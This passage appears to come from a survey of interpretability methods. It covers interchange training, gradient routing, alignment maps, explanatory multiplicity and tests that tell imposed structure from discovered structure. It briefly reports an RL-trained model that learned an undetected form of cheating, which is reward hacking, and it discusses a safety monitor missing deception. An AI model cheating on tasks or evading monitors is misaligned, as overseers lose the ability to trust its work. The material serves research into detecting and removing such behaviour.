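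Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that units outside the alignment often changed the output of trained transformers, even though interchange accuracy was 100%. Their *strict* version of the method adds a second penalty whenever a swap in an unaligned unit changes the answer, which mostly removed the problem. However, setting unaligned units to zero still affected the output, possibly because later layers depended on those units' constant values.

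Gupta and colleagues used the strict version to build 86 small transformers with known circuits, so that researchers can test circuit-finding methods on them. One such method, ACDC, clearly beat another, Subnetwork Probing, although earlier comparisons had found little difference. This is a good use of imposed structure because testing these methods requires knowing the correct circuit in advance. But each model performs only one task, so the ranking may not hold for large language models.

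Others have applied interchange training to problems where they have a causal theory of the data. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, and warns that different alignments can give different results. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a variant that penalises a network if variables that should be irrelevant affect its output.

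A more extreme approach is to skip training and write algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, as an AI agent does in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026). The agent used Euclid's method of repeated subtraction to compute the greatest common divisor. The models generalised on algorithmic tasks and on three of four language tasks, but the language models were crude because no complete algorithm for those tasks is known. Interchange training has a similar limit, because someone has to write the causal model first.

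### Gradient routing

*Gradient routing* requires no algorithm, only labels for the data that involve a particular skill. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use these labels to control which parts of a network learn from which data. In its simplest form, the update to the parameters $\theta_r$ of region $r$ is

$$\Delta\theta_r = -\eta\, m_r(x)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_r},$$

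where $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $m_r(x)$ is 1 if region $r$ may learn from example $x$ and 0 if not. If one region has a mask of 1 for biology texts and all others have 0, only that region learns from those texts. The masks do not change how the network computes its output. Cloud and colleagues apply them to gradients as these flow back through the activations, which is slightly different from masking the parameter updates.

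The first experiment trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, routing 0–4 to one half of its 32-number code and 5–9 to the other, with a sparsity penalty on the code. A new decoder given only the second half could rebuild 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This failure shows that the training separated the two sets, since an ordinary autoencoder trained on only one of them can also rebuild the other.

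In a language model with 303 million parameters, the word "California" was routed to a single entry of the residual stream in layers 6–18. After training, this entry also promoted "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had not been routed. Adding a number to the entry made the model write about California.

Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related data *absorption*, a term unrelated to feature absorption in sparse autoencoders. They suggest that once a region has learned something useful from labelled data, it also helps on similar unlabelled data. The error on that data is then already small, so training does little to make other regions learn the same thing.

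If a network's skill is confined to one region, deleting that region should remove the skill. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 units in each of the first eight MLP layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text, so the units were clearly used for more than virology. After brief repair training on general text and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology texts but only 0.03 higher on web text. The lasting damage was therefore mostly to biology, and excluding the 20 tokens from the measurement barely changed it.

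In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) mask the parameter updates directly and switch off the reserved region when training on data known to be unrelated to its topic. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, reserved a region for Spanish, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, although it had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Unlabelled Spanish also produced larger relative updates in the reserved region than elsewhere, which supports the absorption explanation.

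They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Relearning it took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. It took only 50 steps for a model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training. The knowledge therefore seems to have been largely absent from the remaining network, not just hidden. The method had a compute penalty of about 5%.

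*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module gave results close to those of a model trained without that subject. Anthropic, which took part in the work, notes that it has not tested the method at frontier scale and that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

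The same idea can help when developers recognise only some unwanted behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a task where it could cheat, with a monitor that detected only one kind of cheating. Penalising that kind taught the model another, which it used in about 26% of attempts. Routing the detected cases to extra units and deleting those units after training reduced all cheating to nearly zero.

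These deletions are interventions on the working model, so they are good evidence that the skill depends on the chosen region. They don't show how the region performs the skill, and the skill is located there because the researchers chose that region.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

Researchers also use interchange interventions to look for an algorithm in a trained network. They do not know which units hold a variable, so they learn an *alignment map* $\phi$, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Usually $\phi$ is a rotation, which fits the linear representation hypothesis.

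Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
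- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example illustrates why this is true. Since the activations identify the input, $\phi$ can compute $6 + 1 = 7$ from the activations for the source 6, 1, 5 and write the result into the first coordinate. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ receives this 7 along with coordinates that identify the base 2, 3, 4. It can then compute $7 + 4 = 11$ and return any activations that make the later layers output 11. The swap succeeds however the network normally adds, because the alignment map computes both sums.

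Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. In their main language task, two people appear in a sentence, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. They ran the task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and used flexible neural networks as alignment maps.

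Interchange accuracy reached 100% in models of every size with random, untrained weights. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes they can. In the largest model, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

The flexible maps did fail one test, with low interchange accuracy on sentences containing names that were not in the maps' training data. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore reveal a map that has memorised its answers.

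Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps helps but does not guarantee a correct result. In *Parasite Features* (2026), some linear maps linked causally unrelated features so that the features together imitated the proposed variable. In one task, the subject's gender ended up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural. The restriction could also miss variables that a model stores nonlinearly, although *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known causal variable of this kind in a pretrained large language model.

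*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three safeguards: separate groups of units for separate variables, tests that penalise maps for ignoring real causal influences, and interventions on several variables at once. It acknowledges that these reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

### Choosing the units before training

Interchange intervention training avoids the most serious part of this objection because it doesn't learn an alignment map. The researcher chooses the ten units before training and copies their values unchanged. If the network answers 11, its own weights must have combined the 7 with the 4, so an untrained network would fail.

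*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment as a division of the units into groups and, for each group, a function from the units' values to the variable's value. Interchange training fixes the groups but not the functions, so the ten units can encode 7 in any way that the later layers can decode, including ways that no person or linear probe could read.

Training can also make networks follow different algorithms for the same task. Suppose the causal model first computes $T = b + c$ and then $a + T$. With the same base and source, the expected answer after a swap is $2 + 6 = 8$ instead of 11. A second network could learn to give that answer, and both networks would add correctly and have perfect interchange accuracy. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher supplies the causal structure in this method.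 Success therefore does not show which algorithm the network would use if trained without the constraint. To find out, researchers would have to search the unconstrained network for the variable, which again requires an alignment map.

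## How to tell structure that was found from structure that was put there

Interchange training can give a network perfect interchange accuracy without showing which algorithm an ordinary network would use. The ordinary network is only one of the things a researcher may want to know about, and a method can succeed on one count and fail on another. It helps to ask four separate questions:

1. If researchers fitted a tool to a finished model, was the structure in the model beforehand?
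2. If the constraint is built in, does the model compute its output through the structure?
3. Does each latent's label cover everything the latent carries?
4. Does the constrained model tell us anything about its unconstrained counterpart?

Four of the cases already described give a good answer to one of these questions and a poor answer to another.

| Case | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
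| Autoencoder latent for "starts with S" | The model used first letters before anyone fitted the autoencoder | The latent does not activate on "short", so its label is inaccurate |
| Jointly trained bottleneck for x-rays | The grade depends only on the concept latents | A latent carries far more about the grade than its concept does |
| Text generator with concept layer, no adversary | The latents detect 14 topics with 99.3% accuracy | Setting a latent produces the chosen topic only 21% of the time |
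| Weight-sparse transformer | Its bracket circuit predicted a mistake of the complete model | Evidence that dense models work the same way is preliminary |

### Does a sparse code describe the model or its data?

Because activations reflect the input text as well as the model, an autoencoder's atom may exist only because of a pattern in the text.

The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…* gives the example of a language model trained on data without Wikipedia. If researchers then fit an autoencoder to the model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia, the autoencoder will probably have a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, although the model had no reason to learn a feature for it.

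The post also describes how this could mislead a safety monitor. Suppose an autoencoder fitted to a model's play in two strategy games has a latent that activates when the model deceives an opponent. The model may have no deception feature. Its deception may come from a more general feature for power dynamics, and the cases in these two games may happen to lie in a similar direction. A monitor that relied on the latent would then miss deception that the same power feature causes in other settings.

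Sparsity could even systematically favour the wrong variables. In one thought experiment from online discussions, a network draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into two numbers, size and furriness, and its later layers draw from these numbers alone. A faithful code needs two active latents per request, but a dictionary with one atom per animal needs only one. Sparsity therefore favours latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", which the drawing layers never use. Researchers could reveal the mistake by setting size and furriness to a combination that matches no known animal. The network should still draw something of that size and furriness, but the dictionary has no atom for it.

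The usual reply is that language models, unlike the animal network, perform a huge number of tasks but only a few at a time. Even if a task uses many variables at once, those variables are inactive most of the time, so a sparse code could recover them. A dictionary of limited size also can't include an atom for every combination of variables. This makes sparse codes more plausible for language models than for the animal network, but it doesn't show that any particular atom is a variable the model uses.

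The forum post proposes a test in which someone tries to tell five real latents from five made-up directions with similar properties, without access to the data set. This should be possible if the model's weights act differently on its own features than on arbitrary directions. The author worries that autoencoders would fail the test but isn't confident that they would. Latents used only as tools for steering or probing don't need to pass it.

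### One behaviour, many explanations

Many researchers want to build structure in from the start because post-hoc explanations are often not unique. Several incompatible explanations can meet the same standard equally well, either across different models or within a single one, which is called *explanatory multiplicity*.

Suppose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, and the target equals both. The models $2x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_2 - x_1$ then make identical predictions on this data, but raising $x_1$ alone increases the output of one and decreases the output of the other. An accurate explanation of one model would therefore be wrong about the other, and which one training produces may depend on chance. The set of models that fit the data about equally well is called the *Rashomon set*.

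Cynthia Rudin, who develops interpretable models, sees an opportunity when many models fit equally well. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she argues that some of those models are often simple or satisfy another constraint we care about. When she worked on maintaining New York's power grid, a black-box model suggested repairs that made no sense. Engineers could check simpler models and help correct the models and the data, and the simpler models ended up more accurate.

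Rudin's mathematical results concern noisy data, which makes simple and complex models hard to tell apart. Her examples include loan decisions, criminal risk and healthcare. The argument is weaker for language models, where complexity clearly helps and constraints such as weight sparsity require a great deal of compute.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs use the Rashomon set to argue against post-hoc methods. Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model that one training run happened to produce. They therefore fix three things before training: the list of concepts, the way the output splits into contributions, and the token that stands for missing input. Explanations of different runs then use the same terms, which makes them easier to compare. But the runs could still compute differently, for example by giving a concept opposite effects or leaving different amounts to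 the residual.

To study multiplicity within one network, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in two ways:

- Starting from the network, they listed every circuit that computed XOR perfectly on its own, and then every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates.
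- Starting from an algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables with perfect interchange accuracy.

Even a single neuron can have two valid readings. Suppose its activation is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 2 if both are. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as true, and AND if we count only those above 1.5. Both gates can be part of an algorithm for XOR.

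The XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or more than 45,000 readings in total. In the search that began with an algorithm, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

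These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate explanations. But the XOR network matched two different algorithms, and choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one. Networks trained on up to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

Larger networks probably have the same problem. The last few layers alone of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs that circuits are not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

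A whole language model is too large to search exhaustively, but a group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all of them on two-step questions, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying in the 12 neurons' values from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Among the questions where this worked, 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B had two subsets that shared no neurons and were each sufficient. Someone who found only one of these subsets could easily mistake it for the mechanism.

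*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same network. In *underspecification*, there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, and allowing fewer kinds of explanation helps. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several pathways, each sufficient on its own, and researchers need more varied interventions to tell them apart. Building in a structure limits the possible explanations, but it can't show that the chosen structure is right.

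Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation always needs to be unique. Several explanations may be adequate if the goal is only to predict or control a model's behaviour. Uniqueness matters more for claims about which algorithm a network runs.

### Five conditions for a built-in explanation

Madsen and colleagues define an *inherently interpretable* model by five conditions on its explanations:

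- Nativeness: the latents in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts how much an intervention changes the output, to within a set tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for this kind of intervention.
- Interpretation: the description of each latent is accurate.
- Coverage: the latents in the explanation account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation states how much is left over.

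A model can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Their example is a latent labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the latent's activation is 0.9 in articles about men's football and 0.5 in articles about women's football. Each unit of activation adds 4 to the logit of "he" relative to "she", and the rest of the model subtracts 2.8. The difference between the two logits is then

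$$4 \times 0.9 - 2.8 = 0.8 \quad \text{or} \quad 4 \times 0.5 - 2.8 = -0.8 .$$

Suppose a user lowers the latent from 0.9 to 0.5 to make an article slightly less about sport. The explanation predicts that the difference will fall by 1.6, and it does, so agreement is perfect. But the model now gives "she" a higher probability than "he", which nobody would expect from the label "sports", so interpretation fails.

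Agreement between predicted and actual effects is weak evidence in a design like Steerling-8B's. The output is a sum of contributions, so the predicted effect of changing one of them is correct by arithmetic, even if the model barely relies on its concepts. Validity is harder to achieve, so Steerling needed steering practice during mid-training.

Coverage also depends on which latents are counted. Steerling's concept contribution includes the unknown concepts, while the study of concept names examined only labelled ones. A user can understand a prediction in named terms only if the latents that provide the coverage are also interpretable.

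The definition also leaves most of the network unexplained. For example, the explanation in Steerling doesn't describe how the backbone determines which concepts are active. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they guarantee answers to specific questions rather than an account of every neuron and attention head. None of the five conditions concerns a comparable model trained without the imposed structure.

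### Five tests on an invented case

Five tests can help answer the four questions. An invented example shows how to interpret them. A company trains a network to predict which customers will cancel their subscriptions after emailing support. The network has a middle layer with 12 concept latents, including "angry", and a residual channel of 64 unlabelled latents. Its predictions are correct for 84% of customers. The company wants to claim that the network relies on anger to make its predictions.

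Researchers can repeat the whole procedure with a theory that cannot be right, for example by shuffling the concept labels, fitting an autoencoder with frozen random parts, or pruning a circuit for a nonsense task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a control of this kind. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond.

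If the real theory scores no better than the wrong ones, the score is not evidence for it, although the theory may still be true. If it beats all of them, the method's flexibility alone is unlikely to explain the score. With $B$ wrong theories, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. Some controls, such as shuffling labels or randomly rotating the activations, take little compute even for large models.

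In the invented case, networks with shuffled labels are also right 84% of the time because the residual channel carries the information they need, so accuracy is not evidence about anger. But replacing the concept latents with their true values raises accuracy by 4 points in the network with real labels and by at most 1 point in each of 20 networks with shuffled labels. This is some evidence that the network with real labels uses its concepts.

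Another experiment by Yavuz shows why the choice of control matters. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. With only that control, the selected neurons might seem to hold information specific to the question. But replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The model relied on these neurons, but their activations were nearly constant, so they probably held nothing specific to the question.

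**Retraining with new seeds** shows whether a result depends on the run. A result that changes between runs describes at most one model. One that stays the same is not an accident of a single run, but the constraint itself may have caused the agreement, so it is best to compare something the constraint does not fix. For example, the labels make all the "angry" latents similar, but they don't determine how those latents affect the output.

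In all five runs of the invented network, switching off "angry" lowers the predicted risk of cancellation by 7 to 10 percentage points. Switching off "mentions a refund" changes it by −5 to +3 points, depending on the run. So the company can make a general claim about anger but not about refunds.

Researchers can write down the effect they expect from an intervention, then test that prediction on new data. The prediction must be able to fail, so an effect that follows from arithmetic doesn't count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting the average gap between predicted and observed effects and measuring specificity, the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the effects on all behaviours tested.

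If the intervention changes the output as predicted, the output depends on the latent in the expected way. If the intervention has no effect, the model either does not use the latent or has another pathway that compensates. A smaller effect than predicted suggests that some of the information bypasses the latent.

The invented network gives angry emails an average risk of 40%, and calm emails that match them on the other concepts a risk of 25%. If anger affects the output only through its latent, switching that latent off in angry emails should lower their average risk to 25%. On 500 emails from the following month, their average risk falls only to 31%. The latent therefore accounts for 9 of the expected 15 points, and most of the other 6 probably go through the residual channel.

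To test for leakage, researchers take examples with the same true value of a concept and try to predict other properties from the latent assigned to that concept. If they can do this better than the concept's value alone allows, the latent's label doesn't fully describe what it encodes. A negative result rules out leakage only for the properties they tried.

Half of the invented company's angry emails come from business customers, and a classifier that sees only the "angry" latent identifies the customer type 70% of the time. Business customers might be angrier, so the company asks people to rate the anger in each email on a ten-point scale. A classifier using these ratings is right only 55% of the time. The latent therefore also carries information about customer type, and some of the 9 points may have nothing to do with anger.

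Researchers can test whether the constraint produced the structure by training the same network on the same data without it and looking for the same structure. They should limit how flexible the search is and repeat it on an untrained network, because a flexible enough alignment map can find almost any algorithm. If the unconstrained network has the structure, and it has the same effect there, it would probably have developed anyway. If the search fails, the constraint probably produced the structure, although researchers may have looked in the wrong place. This test takes a lot of compute for large models because it requires a second full training run.

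The company's unconstrained network is right 86% of the time, so the constraint lowers accuracy by 2 points. A linear probe detects anger in the unconstrained network's middle layer with 91% accuracy. But when researchers set angry emails' activations along the probe's direction to the average for calm emails, the predicted risk falls only from 40% to 37%. Doing the same along random directions changes the predicted risk by up to 1 point.

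The company can say that its constrained network uses a latent combining anger with customer type, and that this latent accounts for 60% of the expected effect. The company has little evidence that the unconstrained network relies on anger to the same extent.
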